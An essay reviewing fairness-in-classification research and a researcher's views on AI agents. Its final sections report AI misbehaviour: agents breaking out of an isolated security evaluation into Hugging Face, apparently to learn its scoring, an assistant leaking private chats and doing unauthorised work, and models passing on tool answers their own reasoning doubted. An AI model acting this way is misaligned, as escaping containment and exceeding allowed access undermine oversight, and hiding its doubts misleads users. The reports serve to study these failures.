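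Whether the original classifier shows disparate mistreatment, and against which group, depends on which of the five measures is used. Combining the published rates with the group sizes gives an overall error rate of about 33 per cent for black defendants and 34 per cent for white defendants, so on that measure there is almost no disparate mistreatment. Among the people the classifier flagged, about 32 per cent of the black defendants and 40 per cent of the white defendants did not reoffend, so on that measure white defendants fared worse.

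### The impossibility results

The measures disagree because the groups' rates of reoffending differ. Let p be the share of a group that reoffends and v the precision, the share of flagged people who reoffend. Counting the people in each category gives

false positive rate = p/(1 − p) × (1 − v)/v × (1 − false negative rate).

For the COMPAS data, p/(1 − p) is 1.10 for black defendants and 0.64 for white defendants. If a classifier has a precision of 65 per cent and a false negative rate of 40 per cent in both groups, its false positive rate must be 35 per cent for black defendants and 21 per cent for white defendants. As long as a classifier flags some people rightly and others wrongly, it can't have the same precision, false negative rate and false positive rate in groups with different values of p.

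This is the core of Chouldechova's result. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan proved a similar one for risk scores. A score is calibrated if 60 per cent of the people it puts at 60 per cent risk reoffend, and likewise for other risk levels. A score that is calibrated within each group can't also give reoffenders the same average score in every group and do the same for non-reoffenders, unless the groups reoffend at the same rate or the score predicts perfectly. Zafar and colleagues conclude that no classifier can meet all five of their conditions when the groups reoffend at different rates.

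False positive and false negative rates can still both be equal across groups, but then the share of flagged defendants who reoffend differs between groups. If the false positive rate were 25 per cent and the false negative rate 45 per cent in both groups, 71 per cent of flagged black defendants would reoffend, compared with 59 per cent of flagged white defendants. A judge who knew this would have a reason to take the flag more seriously for black defendants, and doing so would undo some of the equality.

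The theorems also leave room for approximate fairness, since they rule out only exact equality. *Fair Classification by Direct Intervention on Operating Characteristics* (2025) presents a method for limiting the gaps in acceptance rates, error rates and precision at once, and tests it on COMPAS and census income data. *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026) questions the theorems' assumption that people behave the same whatever the classifier does. If people respond to what is at stake, changing the stakes can remove the conflict between equal error rates and equal precision. This seems more plausible for loan applicants than for defendants.

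### Constrained training against post-processing

One cut-off per group usually can't equalise two error rates across groups at once, so post-processing may also have to decide some people's cases at random. Cruz and Hardt point out that exact equality can keep all groups but one below the accuracy they could otherwise reach. In their example, allowing a gap of 5 points removes the need for randomisation.

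They argue that earlier comparisons were unfair to post-processing in two ways. Researchers compared methods built on different underlying models, and they required post-processing to equalise error rates exactly while the other methods only came close. The COMPAS table shows the second problem. Post-processing seems to lose accuracy, scoring 0.645, but when it equalised only false positive rates it scored 0.659, close to the covariance constraint's 0.661, and left slightly smaller gaps.

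To compare methods on equal terms, Cruz and Hardt "unprocess" each model by choosing the group cut-offs that maximize its accuracy, regardless of fairness. They then take the most accurate model and post-process it to every level of fairness. Across 11,000 models and six datasets, this matched or beat everything else they tested, within the margin of error. They did not test Zafar and colleagues' method. On three of the five main datasets, the most accurate model had been trained with a fairness method, so such training can still help by producing better scores. The data were all tables of survey answers, and the result may not hold for images or text.

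*Fairness vs Performance* (Wilms and Heitz, 2026) supports this with a proof that, for a wide class of fairness measures, the best trade-offs always consist of a separate threshold for each group, whatever technique produces them. The theorem covers one measure at a time, so it doesn't apply to equal false positive and false negative rates together. Wilms and Heitz also examined a constrained classifier trained on the Adult income data without access to gender, and found that it had learned to imitate separate thresholds for men and women. *Bayes-Optimal Fair Classification with Multiple Sensitive Features* (2025) describes how the best blind classifier shifts each person's threshold based on how likely they are to belong to each group. An optimal blind classifier therefore has to guess group membership from proxies, which is the practice Lipton and his colleagues objected to.

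Combining the approaches doesn't seem to help much. In *Demystifying the Optimal Fair Classifier in Multi-Class Classification* (2026), constrained training followed by post-processing generally gave results between those of the two methods used alone, and the training took more computation.

Post-processing can still widen the gaps it is meant to narrow. In *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm*, Narla (2026) applied a standard tool to eight evaluations to try to equalize acceptance rates. The tool narrowed the gap in 9 of 14 cases where it had been above 20 points, but widened it in 3 of 4 cases where it had been below 5. Very small groups explain most of the failures among the large gaps. For instance, the COMPAS test set had only one Native American defendant. When groups of fewer than 30 people are excluded, the tool narrows the gap in 13 of 14 cases. The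 remaining failure disappeared when Narla chose the thresholds on data the model had not seen in training.

The evidence on accuracy favours post-processing when a decision-maker is allowed to use the sensitive attribute. The main remaining argument for constrained training is that decision-makers are often not allowed to use it, which is why *Operationalizing Fairness* (2026) uses a single threshold for everyone.

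### What a group would prefer

In their third paper, *From Parity to Preference-based Notions of Fairness in Classification* (2017), Zafar, Valera and colleagues dropped that restriction and asked when separate rules for each group might be acceptable to all of them. They wanted more accurate decisions. If one feature predicts repayment well for women and another for men, a single rule will work badly for one group, and requiring equal acceptance rates may only take loans away from the group it works well for.

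Write B_z(θ) for the share of group z that receives the beneficial decision under rule θ. Let θ_z be the rule for group z, and θ′ some classifier with equal acceptance rates. Preferred treatment requires

B_z(θ_z) ≥ B_z(θ_z′) for all groups z and z′,

so no group would do better under another group's rule. Preferred impact requires

B_z(θ_z) ≥ B_z(θ′) for every group z,

so every group does at least as well as it would under parity. The first condition comes from envy-freeness, a standard in the theory of fair division under which nobody would swap their share for someone else's. The second comes from bargaining theory, with parity as the outcome if the parties fail to agree.

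Suppose a bank's parity classifier accepts 40 per cent of each of two groups, and separate classifiers would give these results:

| | Under A's rule | Under B's rule | Under parity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 50% | 45% | 40% |
| Group B | 42% | 45% | 40% |

Each group does better under its own rule than under the other's (50 per cent against 45 for group A, and 45 against 42 for group B), so the bank offers preferred treatment. It also offers preferred impact, because both groups get more than the 40 per cent they would get under parity. It does not satisfy parity, because group A's rate is higher than group B's.

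Whether a classifier satisfies preferred impact depends heavily on the parity classifier it is compared with. If the comparison classifier instead accepted 47 per cent of each group, group B's 45 per cent would no longer be enough, and if it refused everybody, any classifier would pass. The groups' preferences are also assumed, since nobody asks the groups what they want. The formula counts a higher acceptance rate as better, even for borrowers who will default.

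For training, the researchers replaced acceptance counts with the sum of the accepted people's distances from the boundary, which again gives a convex-concave problem. On artificial data, separate unconstrained classifiers were 87 per cent accurate, a parity classifier was 57 per cent accurate, and preferred impact reached 76 per cent. Preferred treatment also reached 87 per cent, but it accepted 20 per cent of one group and 84 per cent of the other. This satisfies the definition because only 17 per cent of the first group would have been accepted under the other group's rule. The condition prevents envy between groups but doesn't limit how unequal their acceptance rates can be.

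The researchers then used the COMPAS data, the Adult income data and New York police records of street stops. On all three, preferred treatment was about as accurate as no constraint, and preferred impact was more accurate than parity, with the largest gain on the police data. Requiring both conditions was slightly less accurate than parity on the Adult data, perhaps because each group's classifier learns from only part of the data.

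These gains require disparate treatment, since each group has its own rule. The researchers suggest that preferred treatment avoids the charge of reverse discrimination, because no group would want to switch rules. But a single person can sue. In the bank example, B's rule accepts 45 of every 100 applicants from B, and A's rule would accept 42. The two rules may accept different people, so as many as 42 of the 55 applicants from B whom the bank refuses could have got the loan under A's rule. Each of them would have a reason to want to switch, even though B as a group would not.

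In *Envy-Free Classification*, Balcan, Noothigattu and colleagues (2018) note that fair division requires individuals to be free of envy. They object to group notions because the result can be "patently unfair to individuals", and instead require that no person prefer anyone else's outcome to their own. Zafar and his colleagues had acknowledged that some members of a group may not share its preference, and left individual preferences to future work.

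Individual envy-freeness is too strict for a bank. *Preference-Informed Fairness*, by Kim, Korolova and colleagues (2019), observes that under this standard, if everyone wants the same outcome and one person gets it, everyone must get it, whatever their qualifications. They propose allowing envy between people who differ enough in relevant qualities, and letting similar people receive different outcomes when each is happy with their own. That helps with job advertisements, where people want different things. When all the applicants want the loan, the proposal reduces to the rule that similar applicants should have similar chances, and somebody still has to decide how similar two applicants are.

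## Procedures, platforms and Gummadi's views on AI

A classifier can pass any of these tests and still use information that people think it should not use, such as whether a defendant's father was ever arrested. In *Human Perceptions of Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making*, Grgić-Hlača, Gummadi and colleagues (2018) asked Americans which inputs a court may fairly use to predict a defendant's behaviour. The study falls under Gummadi's procedural principles. The researchers also took the grant's idea of fairness as perceived justice literally by measuring perceptions.

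The grant did not pay for the study. The researchers ran their surveys in September and October 2017, just after the ERC's call closed, and presented the paper in April 2018, before the project began. They credit several funders but not the ERC, and the project's publication list doesn't include the paper.

### Which inputs people think fair

Respondents read that judges in Broward County, Florida, were using a computer program to help decide whom to release on bail before trial. For each of ten kinds of information in the COMPAS questionnaire, they saw a sample question and rated from 1 to 7 how strongly they agreed that using the information was fair. The researchers recruited 196 experienced workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site for small paid tasks, and 380 people chosen by a survey firm to resemble the US population. The table gives the Mechanical Turk workers' ratings.

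| Information about the defendant | Mean rating | Fair (5–7) | Unfair (1–3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current charges | 6.38 | 95% | 3% |
| Own criminal history | 6.37 | 94% | 3% |
| Substance abuse | 4.84 | 68% | 24% |
| Stability of job and housing | 4.49 | 62% | 29% |
| Personality | 3.87 | 46% | 44% |
| Attitudes to crime | 3.63 | 40% | 51% |
| Safety of the neighbourhood | 3.14 | 30% | 64% |
| Criminal history of family and friends | 2.78 | 26% | 67% |
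| Social life and free time | 2.70 | 23% | 70% |
| Education and behaviour at school | 2.70 | 21% | 71% |

More than half of the workers thought five of the ten inputs were unfair. None of the five is a sensitive attribute, so using them would not in itself count as discrimination under the measures that Zafar and his colleagues developed. The survey firm's respondents ranked the inputs similarly but agreed with each other less.

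To find out why people objected, the researchers also had them rate each input on eight properties. Four concern the information itself, namely whether it is reliable, relevant, private, and something a person can change by choice. The other four concern causes and effects. They are whether the input can cause a defendant to breach bail, whether using it can start a vicious cycle, whether using it can harm a legally protected group, and whether it can result from belonging to such a group. The researchers then trained a single logistic regression model to predict from a person's eight ratings of an input whether that person would call it fair, counting neutral ratings as fair. The model was right 88 per cent of the time for the Mechanical Turk workers, compared with 57 per cent for a rule that always predicts "fair". Relevance had by far the largest effect, with each extra point on its scale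 multiplying the odds of a "fair" rating by about 2.5. The two properties concerning protected groups had no significant effect.

Since one model works for nearly everybody, the researchers conclude that people reason about fairness in much the same way and disagree mainly about the properties. Two people may disagree about questions on friends' arrest records because they disagree about whether having such friends makes a defendant more likely to offend. Better data could settle that, so the researchers hope evidence can resolve much of the disagreement about fairness.

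That conclusion depends on relevance being a question of fact, which is doubtful. The survey asked whether the information "is relevant for making this decision". Someone who believes that school grades have no place in a bail hearing may well call them irrelevant, even if they predict reoffending. In that case the model is partly predicting a moral judgement from a reworded version of the same judgement. The researchers had a separate group rate the properties without any question about fairness, and the ratings hardly changed. This shows that asking about fairness didn't distort the answers, but respondents in either survey could have judged relevance on moral grounds.

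The result on discrimination also needs care, because respondents agreed least about the two properties related to it and the researchers never asked whether it would be fair to use race or gender directly. Respondents plainly had other concerns, but they may still have cared about discrimination. It is unclear how far the results apply outside the United States, and later research offers limited help. *Fairness Perceptions of Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2021) reviews 39 studies, of which 23 took place in the United States and eleven dealt with criminal justice.

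A designer could use such a survey to drop the inputs that most people reject. Dropping them would not make the error rates equal. Almost everyone accepted the use of the defendant's own criminal history, which partly reflects where the police look for crime.

### FairRec: exposure for sellers, relevance for customers

Treating one side of a marketplace fairly can disadvantage the other. A site has a limited number of places for recommendations, so recommending one seller leaves less room for others, and customers want the products that suit them best. In *FairRec*, Patro, Biswas and colleagues (2020) designed an algorithm that gives guarantees to both sides. They credit the ERC grant for part of their funding.

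Suppose a platform has n products and recommends k of them to each of m customers. It has a relevance score, V_u(p), that estimates how much each customer u would like each product p. The ordinary method, top-k, shows each customer the k products with the highest scores. A product's exposure is the number of customers who see it, so total exposure is always mk.

The guarantee to sellers is a minimum exposure. The largest minimum that a platform could promise to every product is

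ℓ = ⌊mk/n⌋,

the total divided equally and rounded down, which the theory of fair division calls the maximin share. The guarantee to customers is a weak form of envy-freeness, the idea behind Zafar and colleagues' preferred treatment, applied here to individuals. Envy-freeness up to one item requires that for any two customers u and w, with lists R_u and R_w, there is some product p on w's list such that

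V_u(R_u) ≥ V_u(R_w without p).

A customer may therefore prefer somebody else's list, but only if removing a single product from that list would end the envy.

FairRec works in two phases. The first makes ℓ copies of every product. Customers take turns, in a fixed order, receiving the available product most relevant to them that they don't already have. This continues until the copies run out or the customer whose turn it is can't take any that are left. The second phase fills the remaining places in the same way, starting with the next customer, but without a limit on copies.

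In an example where three customers each get two recommendations, all three score restaurants A, B, C and D at 10, 8, 3 and 1. Top-k shows everyone A and B, so nobody sees C or D. Under FairRec, ℓ is ⌊6/4⌋ = 1, so the first phase has one copy of each restaurant. Customer 1 gets A, customer 2 gets B, customer 3 gets C, and customer 1 then gets D. In the second phase, customers 2 and 3 each get A.

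| | Top-k | FairRec | Relevance under FairRec, as a share of the maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer 1 | A, B | A, D | 61% |
| Customer 2 | A, B | B, A | 100% |
| Customer 3 | A, B | C, A | 72% |

Every restaurant now has at least one viewer. Customer 1 values her own list at 11 and customer 2's at 18, so she would rather have customer 2's. Without A, that list would be worth only 8 to her, so the guarantee holds. The guarantee is weak here because each list has only two items, and ignoring one means ignoring half the list. It is much stronger for a list of twenty.

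Patro and colleagues prove that the algorithm always meets the customers' guarantee and gives every product at least one viewer. At least n − k products get the full ℓ viewers, but the others can fall short because the first phase may stop early.

The researchers tested FairRec in simulations with data from Google Local (11,172 customers and 855 businesses in and around Manhattan) and the music site Last.fm (1,892 listeners and 17,632 artists). With 20 recommendations per customer, top-k gave the less visible half of the artists 11 per cent of all exposure. On the Google data, the less visible half of the businesses got 32 per cent when relevance was a business's rating divided by its distance from the customer, and 5 per cent when a standard machine learning model estimated relevance from past ratings.

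FairRec raised nearly all producers to the guaranteed minimum exposure by taking exposure from the popular ones. The average loss of exposure compared with top-k was as high as 20 per cent, counting producers who gained as zero. The researchers describe the loss of relevance for customers as marginal, and in their plots FairRec comes close to top-k. Always recommending whatever had the least exposure so far made exposure almost equal, but reduced relevance for customers far more.

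The researchers compare their guarantee to a minimum wage. They reject equal exposure for all as too harsh, partly because it might discourage producers from improving. But the full guarantee comes close to equal exposure. For the Google data it is ⌊11,172 × 20 / 855⌋ = 261 customers per business, while the average is 261.3. If every business got exactly its minimum, only 285 of the 223,440 places would remain to be assigned by relevance. In the experiments, exposure under FairRec was about as equal as under random recommendation. A platform that wants something more like a minimum wage would have to guarantee only a fraction of ℓ, which the researchers also tested. Lower guarantees left exposure less equal, but they reduced relevance for customers and exposure for popular producers by smaller amounts.

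FairRec also treats all places on a list as equal, although people pay more attention to the top. A platform could meet its guarantee to a small restaurant by putting it last on 261 lists. Each product gets the guarantee regardless of quality, so a seller could also gain exposure by splitting one product into several listings. The relevance scores are the platform's own estimates. No customers used the system, so the simulations can't show whether people would notice the difference.

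### Audits of Facebook and Amazon

FairRec can help sellers only if a platform adopts it. The project's publication list, *Foundations for Fair Social Computing*, also includes audits, in which researchers examine a platform from outside. In *On Microtargeting Socially Divisive Ads* (2019), Ribeiro, Saha and colleagues studied ads that the Internet Research Agency, a Russian company, ran on Facebook before the 2016 US election. Many were about divisive subjects such as immigration and the policing of racial minorities.

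The researchers surveyed samples of Americans chosen to match the census. They asked whether people approved of an advertisement, thought its content was false, and would report it. People with different political views reacted very differently to many of the advertisements. The researchers then compared these reactions with the audiences the agency had targeted. Facebook's advertising tools let a buyer choose an audience by traits such as interests and location, and the agency had used them to direct divisive advertisements at groups that already felt aggrieved about the subject.

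This kind of targeting also makes abuse harder to detect, because people who dislike an advertisement are the most likely to report it, and a well-chosen audience includes few of them. The study can't show whether the advertisements changed anyone's vote, because the surveys measured only how people reacted to them.

In *When the Umpire is also a Player* (2021), Dash, Chakraborty and colleagues audited Amazon by comparing its sponsored recommendations of related products with its ordinary ones. The sponsored ones favoured Amazon's own brands more strongly.

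In the project's final report on CORDIS, Gummadi's team claims that its advertising studies "directly led to changes" in how some widely used advertising platforms operate, and that policymakers have referred to the studies. The team says the studies revealed four harms: leaks of users' private data to advertisers, incomplete or inaccurate explanations of why a user saw an advertisement, discriminatory targeting of advertisements for jobs, housing and financial services, and malicious targeting to provoke conflict or influence elections. It does not name a platform, a change or a policymaker, so readers cannot match the claim to a particular decision. Even if a change were identified, it would be hard to credit to one research group, because journalists, civil rights organisations and regulators were also pressing Facebook over its advertising at the time.

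### Gummadi's views on AI agents

By the end of the project, Gummadi was describing a broader problem than unfair decisions. In the abstract of his 2023 Delft lecture, *Foundations for Fair Social Computing*, he warns that if today's concerns go unaddressed, the next generation of computing systems will serve "the wants of a few rather than the welfare of the many", and may affect people's lives in unpredictable, unintended or unwanted ways.

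He applies the same concern with design to AI agents in the Max Planck Society's *The foundations of AI systems are flaky*, an interview that MPI-SWS announced in about spring 2026. He argues that an AI model on its own isn't active in any sense, much as a car engine does little until somebody connects it to fuel and a transmission. The model gets its agency from the "computing architecture" around it, meaning the rules that designers set for what it can and can't do. In his comparison, an airport gate agent who can only look up answers in a rule book is carrying out an algorithm, while one with the power to decide unforeseen cases has agency. The main change in AI models over the past two years has been the power to call on tools such as search engines and calculators at their own discretion.

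On this view, people can take agency away as well as give it. When the interviewer asks about general intelligence, intentions and consciousness, Gummadi says nobody knows how to measure them. He prefers to study architectures, because engineers can change those if society dislikes the results.

He calls the foundations of these systems "extraordinarily flaky", and his main evidence is a test with a false calculator. His group gave language models a calculator for sums they could not reliably do themselves, then replaced its answers with wrong ones to see whether the models would detect the errors. The results varied. In one case, the model's written reasoning included a rough estimate and the conclusion that the calculator must be wrong, but the model still passed on the wrong answer, on the grounds that the user might know better. In a similar test, the researchers had a weather tool report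 85 degrees Celsius in Boston in February. The model treated the units as a mistake and answered 85 degrees Fahrenheit, which is about 30 degrees Celsius and still implausibly hot for the month.

Gummadi doesn't name a paper for the calculator test. *To Call or Not to Call* (Wu, Lee and colleagues, 2026), which he co-wrote with Zafar and others, also gives models a calculator and a web search, but it examines an earlier decision, whether to use the tool at all. The researchers compare each model's results without the tool, with compulsory use of it, and with a free choice. Models often chose badly. When GPT-OSS-120B could already describe a person or thing accurately from memory, making it search the web lowered the accuracy of its answer in 32 per cent of cases.

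Others have tested false answers directly. *Tools Fail* (2024) had already used a broken calculator to study whether models detect errors that come without a warning. In *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, Yang, Song and colleagues (2026) provide figures that Gummadi's anecdotes lack. They gave 14 models 300 arithmetic problems and a code-running tool, then altered the numbers it returned. In the milder version, they multiplied or divided each number by up to two and reversed its sign in half the problems. On average, the models gave the false number as their answer 36 per cent of the time. The rate ranged from 5 per cent for one model to 60 per cent for another, so Gummadi's description of his own results, "a variety of patterns", also fits these.

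The models could solve 85 per cent of the problems without the tool, so they were often able to check its output. Yet even on problems they had solved, they adopted the tool's false number a third of the time. They adopted the same output much less often when it came from the user. Yang and colleagues also found cases where a model's written reasoning included doubts about the result or the right answer, but the model then gave the user the wrong answer without a warning. Instructions to verify results reduced the problem. These findings support Gummadi's emphasis on architecture, since how a system presents information to a model, and what it tells the model to do, affect how far the model relies on a tool.

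His students found other weaknesses in OpenClaw, a personal assistant that runs on a user's own device and can control files, email and messaging accounts. One student got it to reveal private WhatsApp conversations. In another case, a group member was only supposed to chat with a colleague's assistant but had it write research reports at the colleague's expense. Gummadi says a human assistant would have refused.

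He is less worried about an AI that pursues its own interests. He believes things can't go massively wrong in that way "unless we design a catastrophically bad system", though he adds that people sometimes seem to be heading in that direction. An incident a few months later, in July 2026, tested this view. OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated during a security evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated in August and found that the agents' main motive seemed to be learning how the evaluation was scored.

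This incident can be read as the kind of design failure Gummadi describes, because the agents had powerful tools and an enclosure that didn't hold. The motive METR found also came from the task, so it is not clearly self-interest. But the failure happened at a leading AI company, in an evaluation of dangerous abilities, which suggests that such failures are easier to produce than the word "catastrophically" implies. His claim would also be impossible to refute if every such incident counted as proof that the design was catastrophically bad. To make it testable, he would need to specify in advance which designs are bad enough.

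Gummadi makes a similar demand of lawmakers. He observes that some policy frameworks call for audits of large online platforms to find and reduce systemic risks, but don't specify how to do this. He doesn't name a law, though the description fits the European Union's Digital Services Act. For instance, an auditor checking whether a platform's recommendations polarise its users needs a measurable definition of polarisation and a way to separate the platform's effect from that of everything else its users read. Gummadi expects no easy solutions, partly because society would first have to agree on what it wants from the platforms. He also worries that fewer and fewer people understand these systems, and that people who see the harm without understanding its cause will settle for simple remedies that don't last.
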